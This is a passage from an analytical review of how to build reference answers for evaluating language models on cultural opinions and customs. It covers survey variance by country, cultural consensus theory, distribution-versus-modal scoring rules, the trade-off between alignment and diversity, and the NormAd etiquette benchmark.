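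In that example, country is by far the most informative label, but it leaves 84% of the disagreement unexplained. An evaluator who replaced country with gender or age would lose information. One who stored a single answer per country would discard that 84%. Subdividing by gender as well would recover almost none of it, because most of the disagreement is between people of the same country and gender.

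### Variation in people and variation in model fit

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, report percentages that look like a contribution to the same dispute. They used the European Social Survey, an academic survey whose eleventh round interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They put its questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and took the model's most frequent answer. The prompts named no country. Each respondent then received a score for how close the model came to that person's own answers:

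score(person, model) = average over questions of [1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options]

Country alone explained between 7.3% (for Mistral's large model) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in these scores. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, together explained a similar amount. Country and these characteristics combined explained up to 42.8%.

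These percentages describe variation in how well a model fits people, not how much people's values vary. The share that country explains is nearly four times as large for one model as for another, even though the respondents and their answers were the same for all ten models, so the difference comes from the models' answers. Two people who disagree sharply can also get the same score. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, respondents who chose 2 and 8 are equally far from it.

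The study is still useful for choosing a population unit, because it shows where a national average hides poor performance. Among personal characteristics, the widest gap was between religious denominations, about 0.05 between Muslims and Protestants. The gap between Sweden, where the models fitted best, and Bulgaria, where they fitted worst, was 0.09. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to have the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on, the gaps between countries barely shrank, so demographic labels can't replace country labels.

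| Source | What varies | Result for country |
|---|---|---|
| Taras and colleagues | Average values of study samples | 16–21% of the variance |
| Jian and colleagues | Answer distributions of matched groups | Larger differences than by gender, age, education or income |
| Wightman and colleagues | Closeness of a model to each respondent | 7.3–27.8% of the variance |

### How cultural consensus theory works

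When people give different answers, they may hold different views, or they may share one view that some know better than others. Cultural consensus theory is a way to tell these cases apart. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists who interview people about a subject, such as plant names or the causes of illness, without knowing the right answers or which informants are knowledgeable. It is based on the idea that people who know the answers agree with each other more than people who guess do.

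The model gives each person i a competence Dᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know guesses among the L options. The probability of a correct answer is then

P(i is correct) = Dᵢ + (1 − Dᵢ) / L

so a person with a competence of 0.7 gets 76% right on five-option questions. Two people are certain to match when both know the answer, and otherwise match by luck with probability 1/L:

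matches(i, j) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

Rearranging removes the lucky matches:

agreement(i, j) = (L × matches(i, j) − 1) / (L − 1) = DᵢDⱼ

The left side comes from the interviews alone, so the method can estimate competence without an answer key.

Suppose four villagers answer 20 yes-or-no questions about local wedding customs. Ana, Ben and Chloe match each other on 18 questions, and each of them matches Dan on 14. With two options, 18 matches out of 20 become an agreement of 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and 14 become 0.4. The agreement matrix is:

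| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chloe | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Dan | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Researchers then calculate the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern of agreement each independent dimension accounts for. If everyone draws on one answer key, a single dimension should account for most of the pattern. Here the eigenvalues are 2.86, 0.74, 0.2 and 0.2. The first is 3.9 times the second, and researchers conventionally accept a ratio of at least 3 as evidence of a single key.

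The competence scores come from the eigenvector that belongs to the first eigenvalue, multiplied by that eigenvalue's square root. Ana, Ben and Chloe each score 0.91 and Dan 0.59. (The 1s on the diagonal make these slightly too high, and fuller versions of the method correct for that.)

Finally, the scores weight the votes. If Ben and Chloe say guests should bring money, while Ana and Dan say they should not, a plain count is tied, but the weighted count is 1.83 to 1.51 in favour of money. Romney and colleagues use Bayes' theorem for this step, which gives "yes" a probability of about 85%.

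Now suppose the villagers form two pairs, Ana with Ben and Chloe with Dan. Members of a pair still match on 18 questions, but people from different pairs match on only 10, as expected by chance. The two largest eigenvalues are both 1.8, so their ratio is 1 and the method correctly finds no common key.

If the pairs instead hold opposite views and match on just 2 questions, the ratio rises to 17, so the village passes the test for consensus despite this split. The division shows in the signs of the scores, which are positive for one pair and negative for the other. Researchers therefore check for negative scores as well as the ratio. *Physician professionalism*, which compares generations of doctors, accepts a cohort only if fewer than 5% of its members have a negative score.

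### Applying it to the World Values Survey

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to 10 countries and 12 subject areas in wave 7 of the World Values Survey. Five of the countries have low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five have high diversity (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). For each country and subject, they estimated one answer key from the human respondents and another from 10 language models, each prompted in six ways to answer as someone from that country. They then counted how often the two keys matched.

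| Subject area | Keys match, low-diversity countries | Keys match, high-diversity countries |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% |
| Perceptions of corruption | 88% | 80% |
| Political culture and regimes | 49% | 24% |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% |

The large contrast between religion and politics is in how well the models' key matches the human one. It does not mean that Peruvians or Germans agree with each other more about religion than about politics. Differences in the number of answer options may also explain part of the contrast, since two keys are more likely to match by chance on a question with two options than on one with ten.

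Pothugunta and Lalor also compared how strongly the models agreed among themselves with how strongly the humans did, using the first eigenvalue's share of the sum of all eigenvalues. On religious values, the models' share was about 17 percentage points higher than the humans', which they interpret as models exaggerating a real consensus. On happiness in the low-diversity countries, the models' share was 30 points lower.

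The first of these findings needs caution because cultural consensus theory assumes that informants answer independently. Sixty sets of answers from ten models, several of them different sizes of the same model, are not independent, and they may agree because the models share training data. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which panels of four AI personas per country answered 310 moral dilemmas and reached median eigenvalue ratios of 22 to 23, far above the threshold of 3. All the personas in a panel came from one model, so a high ratio was expected and is poor evidence of a shared human culture.

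### Where the method's assumptions fail

Romney and colleagues built the theory for shared knowledge and stated three assumptions: one answer key applies to everyone, people answer independently, and each person's competence is the same on every question. They write that if the data violate these assumptions, the model does not apply, perhaps because the culture has no common answer on the subject.

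Many uses of the method stay within this limit. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* analyses what 135 traditional birth attendants and other local women believed about bleeding after childbirth. Some people plausibly know the local theory of this subject better than others. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* applies the method to community norms, with 392 respondents. The method suits norms reasonably well because a person can be right or wrong about what the neighbours expect.

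The method is poorly suited to personal opinions. A German can know German culture well and still think divorce is wrong, but the method will give that person a low competence score for disagreeing with most other Germans, and therefore less weight in the answer key. The estimated key then leans further towards the majority than the survey did. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that their scores measure closeness to the majority pattern rather than better knowledge. This is a good reason to use the ordinary survey distribution instead for reference answers about opinion.

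Their method can also produce a key that few people chose, because it rounds a weighted average of the numbered responses to the nearest option. If 45% of a country chooses 1 on a ten-point scale, 45% chooses 10 and 10% chooses 5, the average with equal weights is 5.45 and the key becomes 5, which only 10% chose. They also discard the sign of each person's score before using it as a weight. In a country with two opposed camps, this hides the negative scores that would indicate the split, and the average again falls in the middle. Pothugunta and Lalor call the averaging a heuristic and name a formal model for ordered answers as the alternative.

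The threshold of 3 is also only a rule of thumb. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios for eight datasets, including quizzes on American state capitals, which have a correct answer key. Four of the eight ratios fell between 2.6 and 2.9, and the consensus model still performed well on those datasets. But *What makes partnerships work?* found an overall ratio of 2.96 together with signs of subgroups whose members agreed with each other beyond the general consensus. Researchers can conclude very little from a ratio near 3 without examining the variation that the first dimension leaves unexplained. Later versions of the theory, such as the one in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), allow several answer keys instead of one.

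For questions of custom, the method has the advantage of needing few people. Romney and colleagues got good results from as few as four informants on familiar subjects, and *Physician professionalism* calculates a minimum of 28 per generation for an average competence of 0.5. Such small samples are enough only because the aim is to recover one shared answer.

### When to split a country

An evaluator should use the whole country's response distribution as the default reference. Separate references for regions, religions or age groups are worth adding when the groups' answers differ by more than sampling error and by enough to change what a model should say, for instance when the groups have different most common answers. The national distribution should stay in the answer key even then, because it is still the right answer to a question about the whole country.

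Suppose that 60% of a country belongs to one religion and 40% to another, and that 80% of the first group and 30% of the second call divorce unacceptable. The national figure is 60%, which describes neither. In a survey of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is

margin = 1.96 × √{d × [p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]}

where d is the design effect of clustered interviewing. With d = 2 the margin is 7.8 points. The gap is 50 points and the modal answer changes, so the split is justified. Two regions of the same sizes that differed by six points would not qualify.

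For questions of custom, the evaluator can use consensus analysis to test for one shared model, first in the full sample and then in each group separately. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* does this with urban and rural groups. If each group shares a model but the full sample does not, each group should have its own answer key. If the full sample also shares a model, the evaluator should still compare the two groups' keys, since the groups may agree on most questions and differ on a few.

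The best characteristic to try first depends on the question. In one test, Wu and colleagues found that adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced a model's error by 0.199 on questions about health and the environment, but by only 0.023 across all of GlobalOpinionQA. Gender made the least difference in Jian and colleagues' comparison, but women accounted for most of the rise in Indian disapproval of divorce between Pew's two surveys. It is better to choose a few characteristics in advance, for reasons specific to the question, than to try them all. An evaluator who tests 100 splits where no real differences exist will still find about five that appear statistically significant at the 95% level.

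Combining characteristics quickly makes the groups in a survey sample very small. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) defines groups by labels such as "Chinese, Buddhist". The World Values Survey records enough about respondents to define much narrower groups, but Jian and colleagues stopped at country plus two characteristics because adding more left too many groups with ten people or fewer. Even a group of 11, the smallest they kept, has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

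Estimating the share of a group that gives a particular answer to within 5 points requires 385 effective interviews, or 770 actual ones with a design effect of 2. The World Values Survey's usual 1,200 effective interviews are therefore enough for three groups of equal size. A typical Pew sample of 1,000, equivalent to about 500 after clustering, is enough only for the country as a whole. To include enough members of a 10% religious minority, an ordinary national sample would need 7,700 people. Interviewing extra members of the minority is much cheaper, but the survey organisation has to do it during fieldwork, and the national figure must then be weighted to reflect the minority's true share of the population. An evaluator who works with published data can't add those interviews, so when a group has too few, it is better to store only the national distribution and note that the minority's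 answer is unknown.

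## Choosing between the commonest answer and the full spread of answers

People in even a well-chosen group usually disagree, so an evaluator has to decide what to score a model's answer against. The target could be the most common answer, the percentage of people who gave each answer, or a set of acceptable answers, meaning every answer with enough support that a fair reply should mention it.

Australian opinion on gambling shows how much the most common answer can differ from the full spread of answers. Evans and colleagues report that 33% of adults consider gambling unacceptable, 25% consider it acceptable, and 43% say it is not a moral issue. These shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and rescaling them to 100% gives 32.7%, 24.8% and 42.6%. "Not a moral issue" is the most common answer but falls short of a majority. Adding the reported share for "acceptable" brings it to 68%, a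 clear majority with no moral objection. Since about a quarter or more of adults hold each view, a fair set of acceptable answers would include all three.

### The three targets and when each is best

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to handle disagreement. A steerable model faithfully reflects whatever perspective or group the user names. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. An Overton model presents all the reasonable answers together. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable.

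Distributional pluralism takes the full spread of answers as its target, and Overton pluralism takes the set of acceptable answers. The most common answer doesn't correspond exactly to any kind of pluralism, but it can help check steerable pluralism. When a question steers the model towards a country, the evaluator needs something to compare the reply with, and that country's most common answer is one option. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a population may itself disagree, in which case no single answer represents it faithfully.

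The most common answer best suits someone who needs a single answer. Suppose a newcomer to an office in Sydney asks whether colleagues would object to a small betting pool. "Most people wouldn't" is a good reply, while listing three percentages would be clumsy. However, that reply relies on the merged 68%, not the 43%.

A forecast of opinion needs the full distribution of answers. "Most Australians don't object" is true of both gambling, which 33% call unacceptable, and contraception, which 3% call unacceptable. A government considering a ban on betting advertisements needs to know whether the share who object is closer to 33% or 3%. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a Pew survey in which 54.8% of respondents said that believing in God is important for being good and moral. A model that answers "important" appears fully aligned if only the most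 common answer counts, although 45.2% of respondents disagreed.

A model can match a distribution of answers by varying its replies or by stating the shares in a single reply. Under the definition by Sorensen and colleagues, the model varies its replies, so about a third of the people who ask for an Australian's view of gambling would be told that it is unacceptable. That is right for simulating a thousand respondents, but it doesn't help a person who asks once what Australians think and needs a single reply that states the shares. An evaluator should specify which behaviour the test rewards.

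The set of acceptable answers is best for a fair account of a dispute. A student who asks why Australians disagree about gambling needs to hear the case against it, the case for it, and the view that morality doesn't come into it. Wu and Bodhwani suggest two measures for such a reply:

coverage = supported views the model gives / all supported views

validity = supported views the model gives / all views the model gives

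Coverage and validity are both necessary, because a model can reach full coverage by listing every view it can think of. Suppose a view counts if at least 15% of adults hold it. All three views on gambling then count in Australia, so a reply that presents them all scores 1 on both measures. In Indonesia, where 89% call gambling unacceptable, only that view counts, so the same reply has a validity of one third. Sorensen and colleagues call this risk false balance and suggest, among other remedies, stating how much support each view has.

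The 15% threshold is a choice, and a survey's answer options leave out people's reasons and any views the questionnaire didn't include. An evaluator who wants country-specific sets will probably have to build them. In the literature Wu and Bodhwani reviewed up to October 2026, four eligible papers addressed Overton pluralism, none of them by country. Developers are already training models to give several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system needed a group of community-specific models and another model to combine their outputs.

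### What each scoring rule rewards

The simplest test compares the model's answer with that of a randomly chosen respondent. If the model gives option o with probability P(o) and the population chooses it with probability Q(o), the expected rate of agreement is

match(P, Q) = Σ P(o) × Q(o)

When a model is scored on how often it matches a random respondent, its best strategy is to put all the probability on the answer with the largest Q(o). For Australia, a model that always answers "not a moral issue" matches 42.6% of the time. A model that reproduces Australian opinion exactly, by sampling from the survey distribution, matches only 0.327² + 0.248² + 0.426², or about 35%. A model therefore scores lower under this rule if it represents disagreement accurately.

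Jensen-Shannon distance, the measure used for GlobalOpinionQA, has nearly the opposite effect. The table compares four ways of answering the Australian question. The Brier score is the squared error of the model's stated probabilities, summed over the options and averaged over respondents, with each respondent's answer treated as the outcome.

| What the model does | Top answer correct? | Match with a random respondent | Jensen-Shannon distance (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
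|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not a moral issue" | Yes | 43% | 0.61 | 1.15 |
| Always "unacceptable" | No | 33% | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| One third on each option | No single top answer | 33% | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| The survey's own shares | Yes | 35% | 0 | 0.65 |

As with the Russian question about unmarried sex, an even spread scores far better than a confident answer, with a distance of 0.09 against 0.61, although here the confident answer is the most common one. Confidence in the wrong answer raises the distance only to 0.68. When opinion is this divided, the score mainly measures whether the model is suitably uncertain and is a weak test of its knowledge of Australians.

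Even moderate overconfidence can make a model no more accurate than an even spread. Suppose 43% of people give the most common of three answers. A model that puts that answer at 54% or more, with the other two in the right proportion to each other, is no closer to the true distribution than an even spread is. When the remaining answers are split evenly between the other two options, putting 100% on the most common answer is closer than an even spread only if about three quarters of people or more give that answer.

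The same arithmetic can distort comparisons between countries. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical. By this measure, an even spread over the three gambling options is 0.09 from Australian opinion but about 0.56 from Indonesian opinion, so a model that answered at random would seem to represent Australians much better. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found this pattern in real models. Their answers tended to be evenly spread, and each model consistently appeared more aligned with the groups whose answers were more evenly spread.

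One remedy is to set the score of an even spread at zero, as Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, do:

score = 100 × [1 − TV(model, humans) / TV(even spread, humans)]

A perfect match scores 100. The score makes ignorance visible, but it becomes unstable when people are almost evenly divided, because the denominator is then close to zero. On the Australian question, a model that assigned 100% probability to the most common answer would score about −521. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the dataset average instead of each question's own figure.

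In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of rule can change which method looks better. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer American survey questions as 1,000 personas, and compared the results with a bell curve over the answer options that ignored the question's content. On the General Social Survey, the bell curve matched the full spread of human answers better, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance) of 0.05, against 0.09 to 0.13 for the three sets of personas. But it identified the most common human answer on only 45% of questions, against 67% to 77% for the personas.

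A model's distribution of answers can also look close to the human one while its top answer is wrong. When asked whether they regularly limit the sugar they eat, 57% of respondents chose the first answer but only 34% of the simulated people did, yet the divergence between the two distributions was just 0.03. To test this on a larger scale, Łajewska and colleagues reproduced a model that another team had fine-tuned (trained further) on World Values Survey data. Fine-tuning brought the distribution closer to the human one on 82.5% of questions, but the model's top answer was still wrong on 45.9% of those.

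An evaluator should therefore report a distribution score and a top-answer score separately. The Brier score is also useful when the evaluator has individual respondents' answers, because the true distribution always gets the best expected score. The margin can be small, however; in the Australian example, the true distribution beats the even spread by only 0.02.

### Ordered options

Jensen-Shannon distance treats options as unrelated labels, but many survey questions use a scale. Suppose everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement. One model predicts that everyone somewhat agrees, and another that everyone strongly disagrees. Both predictions have a Jensen-Shannon distance of 1, although the first is much nearer the truth.

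Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, corrects this. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. For K equally spaced options it is

EMD(P, Q) = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

where F_P(k) is the share of P at or below option k, and the sum runs from 1 to K − 1. On a four-point scale, the first model's distance is 0.33 and the second's is 1. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of models with Asian public opinion, uses this measure because it takes the order of the options into account.

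The measure only makes sense when the answer options have a natural order, and the options in the gambling question don't. If an evaluator keeps the order "unacceptable, acceptable, not a moral issue", a model that is certain of the most common answer is at a distance of 0.45 from the Australian responses. Moving "not a moral issue" to the middle reduces the distance to 0.29, even though the model's answer and the Australian responses are the same. Total variation distance is better for unordered options because it treats them all as equally far apart.

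Earth mover's distance can also miss polarisation. If half the population chooses 1 on a five-point scale and the other half chooses 5, a model that puts all its probability on 3, which nobody chose, has a distance of 0.5, the same as a model that puts it all on 1. Jensen-Shannon distance separates the two models, giving 1 for the first and 0.56 for the second. Reporting both measures makes sense for an ordered question on which opinion may be polarised.

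### How answers go together in people

All these rules score one question at a time, so they cannot show whether the model gets the right combinations of answers. In Pew's survey, 33% of Australians call gambling unacceptable and 36% say the same of viewing pornography. The share who object to both would be about 12% if the two opinions were unrelated, 33% if everyone who objects to gambling also objected to pornography, and zero if the two groups did not overlap. A model could match both percentages exactly and still be wrong about how many people object to both.

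Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce such links. They used 193 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women, old people and conservatives. They compared two versions of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model. One received a prompt naming the group, and the other, OpinionGPT, used components fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. Each version answered every question 500 times per group.

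On single questions, OpinionGPT was closer to the human distribution for eight of the ten groups. To examine the links between questions, the researchers calculated the model's average answer to each question for each group. They then measured how strongly the averages for each pair of questions correlated across the groups. They did the same for the humans and correlated the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 would mean the model had the same pattern of links as the humans.

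| | Links between questions | Links between broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Group named in the prompt | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Human answers shuffled at random | about 0 | about 0 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods did poorly here. OpinionGPT, which was better on single questions, was worse overall, although it was slightly closer on the size of the links between individual questions, but not on their pattern.

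This experiment shows how answers correlate across groups, which isn't quite the same as how they correlate across individuals. The model gave each answer independently, so the researchers had no simulated individuals to compare. Each correlation also rests on only ten averages, from groups that overlap. And Phi-3 is too small and too old to represent current models. Even so, the study shows that an evaluator cannot infer how answers correlate from good scores on separate questions.

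A person who asks what Australians think of gambling needs the answers to only one survey question. A researcher who uses a model to simulate voters, or to predict which groups might form a coalition, also needs to know how the same people answered different questions. The reference for that research must come from respondent-level data, because published percentages for each question do not show how the answers are related.

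### The trade-off between alignment and diversity

Developers who train a model to match survey answers risk losing the disagreement that the survey recorded. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured this in six open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They had each model answer 31 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey as each of 80 respondents from each of 14 countries, using a prompt that gave the person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They then fine-tuned each model on answers from 20 other respondents per country and repeated the test. They also trained a second version without the American and Australian data.

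Zhang and colleagues measured alignment as the average similarity between the model's answer and the real respondent's. For ordered questions, two answers a and b had a similarity of 1 − |a − b| / (K − 1). For unordered questions, the similarity was 1 if the answers matched and 0 otherwise. They measured diversity as one minus the similarity between the model's answers for personas from different countries, and multiplied both scores by 100.

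Fine-tuning raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply.

| | Humans | Models before fine-tuning | Models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
| Different options used per question | 3.61 | 2.06–2.66 | 1.06–1.71 |
| Answers that match the commonest human one | 50% | 39–42% | 46–58% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring to the majority, but the last row only partly supports that. A model that always gave the most common human answer would score 100%, and the fine-tuned models scored 58% at most. They almost always gave the same answer to a given question, but it was often not the most common human answer. On a question about trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of humans chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much".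 The researchers describe that option as a safe middle position close to most people's views. But these models would have scored better with "trust somewhat", because when a majority chooses one option on a scale, that option has the highest average similarity.

Much of the trade-off is probably due to the alignment score, which compares the model with one individual at a time. On the Australian question, for example, a model that samples from the true distribution matches a random respondent 35% of the time, and two of its answers differ 65% of the time. If it always gives the most common answer, it matches 43% of the time, but its diversity drops to zero. A model can therefore raise its alignment score without any new information about Australians. It can avoid the trade-off only by predicting who holds which view, and age, class and marital status are weak predictors of a person's view.

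The setup may also exaggerate the collapse. Zhang and colleagues had the models always output their most probable answer, so a model that gave one option a 60% probability would choose it every time. But they did the same before fine-tuning, so this can't explain the whole collapse. They also found that fine-tuned models relied on a smaller and mostly different set of neurons for these questions, but they do not claim this proves what caused the collapse. Other training methods, such as reinforcement learning, have not been tested this way.

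Average alignment can rise while alignment for particular groups falls. For the worst-served group of Nigerians, fine-tuning on data from all 14 countries lowered alignment in three of the six models. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. When the training data left out the United States and Australia, alignment for this group fell in all six models.

Scoring a model on its full distribution of answers does not prevent it from flattening the differences between countries either. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how far each country's distribution lies from the average of all the countries, and divided the model's result by the human one. A value of 100% means that countries differ as much in the model's answers as in the human ones. When they altered real survey data for six countries by moving each country 20% of the way to the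 common average, only 62% of the original divergence remained, but the ordinary error score barely rose. Even when they gave all six countries the same distribution, the error was only 9.3% of the median for real language models.

With simulated respondents, the most detailed personas usually had the best distribution scores but preserved only 14% to 28% of the divergence between countries on the World Values Survey questions. A short prompt that named the country exaggerated the differences to between 184% and 461% of their real size. The detailed personas may have preserved so little of the divergence because the researchers drew their attributes from a list that took no account of the country. The divergence measure also ignores direction, so a model's score would not change if it swapped the opinions of Kenya and Germany.

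General training to follow instructions can also reduce spread. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after such training, grouping questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly. Training raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed, but made no difference at an entropy of about 0.8 and lowered it on the most divided questions. The Australian gambling question has an entropy of 0.98. Part of the difference between trained and untrained models may come from the method, because the untrained models' distributions came from the probabilities of answer letters, while the trained models stated percentages in words.

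Newer models still give answers that are too uniform. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, found much less variation than in human answers across several model families, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They corrected this after the model had answered. Simply flattening the probabilities tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so they added a term that holds it in place:

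new probability of option k ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k)

Here r_k is the option's position on the scale, T controls the spread, and β keeps the average unchanged. They chose T using other questions, and the variation in the corrected answers came much closer to that in human answers. The correction is easy to apply to questions with ordered answers, but it restores only the amount of disagreement. The distribution can still be wrong even if its average and variance are right, and the correction doesn't show who disagrees.

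### When a modal label is defensible

A single label is a reasonable reference when the question calls for one answer and the survey clearly supports one. If the question asks what "most people" think, the label needs a majority that exceeds the margin of error. A question that asks only for the commonest view can have a label without a majority, but the lead over the runner-up must then be larger than chance would explain. For two options in the same sample, the 95% margin on the lead is

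margin = 1.96 × √{d × [p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n}

where d is the design effect. For a sample of 1,000 with a design effect of 2, the margin on the Australian lead of ten points is 7.6 points. "Not a moral issue" is therefore probably the commonest answer there, although it can't serve as the answer to what most Australians think. For "most Australians have no moral objection", the share is 68% with a margin of about four points, and that label is sound.

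If the lead is within the margin, the evaluator should accept any of the tied answers. Łajewska and colleagues do this by resampling the human answers and giving credit for every option whose confidence interval overlaps with that of the leading one. They note that overlapping intervals do not prove a tie, so the rule is lenient. The French gambling question is a near three-way tie, so the rule would accept all three answers and the item could not test knowledge of the top one.

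The label should also hold under other reasonable ways of grouping the options, unless the question determines the grouping. If the most common answer differs between large groups of people, the label applies only to the nation as a whole.

When people in a country strongly agree, it matters less whether a model is scored against the most common answer or the full spread of answers. On the Indonesian gambling question, a model certain of "unacceptable" has a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.24 from the survey responses, while a model that spreads its probability evenly across the options has a distance of about 0.50. Both kinds of score therefore favour the first model. But such strong agreement is not the norm, since no option drew more than 60% of responses in over half of GlobalOpinionQA's question-country pairs.

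An evaluator should therefore store the distribution even when the test uses a label. The label can be worked out from the distribution, even if the options are later merged differently, but not the other way round. Storing both also lets the evaluator treat some errors as more serious than others. A model that names the wrong top answer for Indonesia makes a serious mistake, while one that picks "unacceptable" for Australia chooses a view that a third of the country holds.

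## Reference answers about manners and customs

According to Bicchieri's account of social norms, a custom can persist even when most people privately dislike it. Suppose a polite guest in some country refuses a second helping twice before accepting, and 70% of people there find this tiresome. If a model's answer were based on a survey of their opinions, a visitor who followed it would accept straight away and look greedy.

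A norm also has conditions, which an average of opinions leaves out. The rule about second helpings may apply to guests but not family, and at a dinner party but not a buffet. A reference answer about custom therefore depends on the rule, the situations it covers and the people it applies to.

### From an etiquette guide to a test item

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) is a large test of this kind, built from etiquette norms for 75 countries in the Cultural Atlas, a website that several Australian organisations created to teach Australians about other cultures. The Atlas's writers interview members of each community, and community experts, religious leaders and academics check the entries. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas records only the dominant culture in each country.

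OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo turned the norms into short stories, nine for each country and type of etiquette, each with a rule of thumb and a more abstract value behind the rule. A character follows the rule in three of the stories (labeled "yes"), breaks it in three ("no"), and does neither in three ("neutral"). The prompt prohibited country names and other geographical hints. In one story for Egypt, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The label is "no" because the rule is to leave a little food.

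GPT-4 also did most of the filtering. In three rounds, it checked whether each story fitted its rule, and the researchers had the ill-fitting stories rewritten. This left 2,726 stories, of which the researchers dropped 73 because the rule did not match the Atlas as it should, and 20 because the value was not a generalisation of the rule. The remaining 2,633 are 943 "yes", 875 "no" and 815 neutral items.

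A model reads the story and answers whether the action is socially acceptable: yes, no or neither. It gets one of three kinds of context:

- the rule itself, which makes the task close to reading comprehension
- the country and the abstract value (for Michael, respect for the host's effort)
- the country alone, so that the model has to know the custom

In the original experiments, GPT-4 scored 87.6% when given the rule. The best models scored 59% to 63% when given the value and country, and 51% to 56% when given only the country.

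### What the validation checked

Rao and colleagues had crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India validate a sample of 300 items, with three workers per item. The workers saw the Atlas entry, the rule, the value, the story and the label, and judged whether these fitted together. Their instructions read, "No prior knowledge of the countries is needed." They had to judge whether the label was correct under the rule as written, so a worker could approve the label on Michael's empty plate without knowing how Egyptians eat.

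The majority approved 87% of the labels. The margin of error is about four points, so if the sample is typical, between 9% and 17% of all the labels would fail this check. Some of the rejections were probably workers' mistakes, because two graduate students who answered 480 items with the rule in front of them matched 95.6% of the labels.

Across all five checks, pairs of workers agreed on 73% of judgments. Researchers usually report such agreement as kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

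κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.56, which is moderate. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which matters when one answer dominates. Two people who each approve 90% of items at random will agree on about 82% of them, so if they agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17.

None of this shows that residents would give the same answers. Only one check used people's own knowledge of their country. Three graduate students each from China, India and South Korea answered 12 items about their own country, but they also saw the value, which is a strong hint. Their majority votes matched 91.6% of the labels overall, but the South Koreans matched only 60% of the "no" labels for South Korea, and kappa among the Indians was 0.41. The figures for single countries mean little with so few items, and the other 72 countries had no such check.

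NormAd's labels are good evidence of what follows from the Cultural Atlas. Their value as evidence of local custom depends almost entirely on how accurate the Atlas is and how faithfully GPT-4-turbo adapted it.

### Neutral items

The neutral items have a more serious fault. Rao and colleagues made them by pairing a story with a norm from a different cultural cluster, using a map that groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. In their example for Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house when another friend arrives unexpectedly, and Alex immediately offers the newcomer some of the meal. The paired norm is that it is okay to compliment food whether or not one likes it. The label is "neutral" because a norm about compliments has no bearing on sharing a meal.

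That label makes sense to someone who can see the rule. If a model is given only "Mexico" and asked whether sharing lunch with a friend is acceptable there, "yes" is a reasonable answer, but NormAd marks it wrong.

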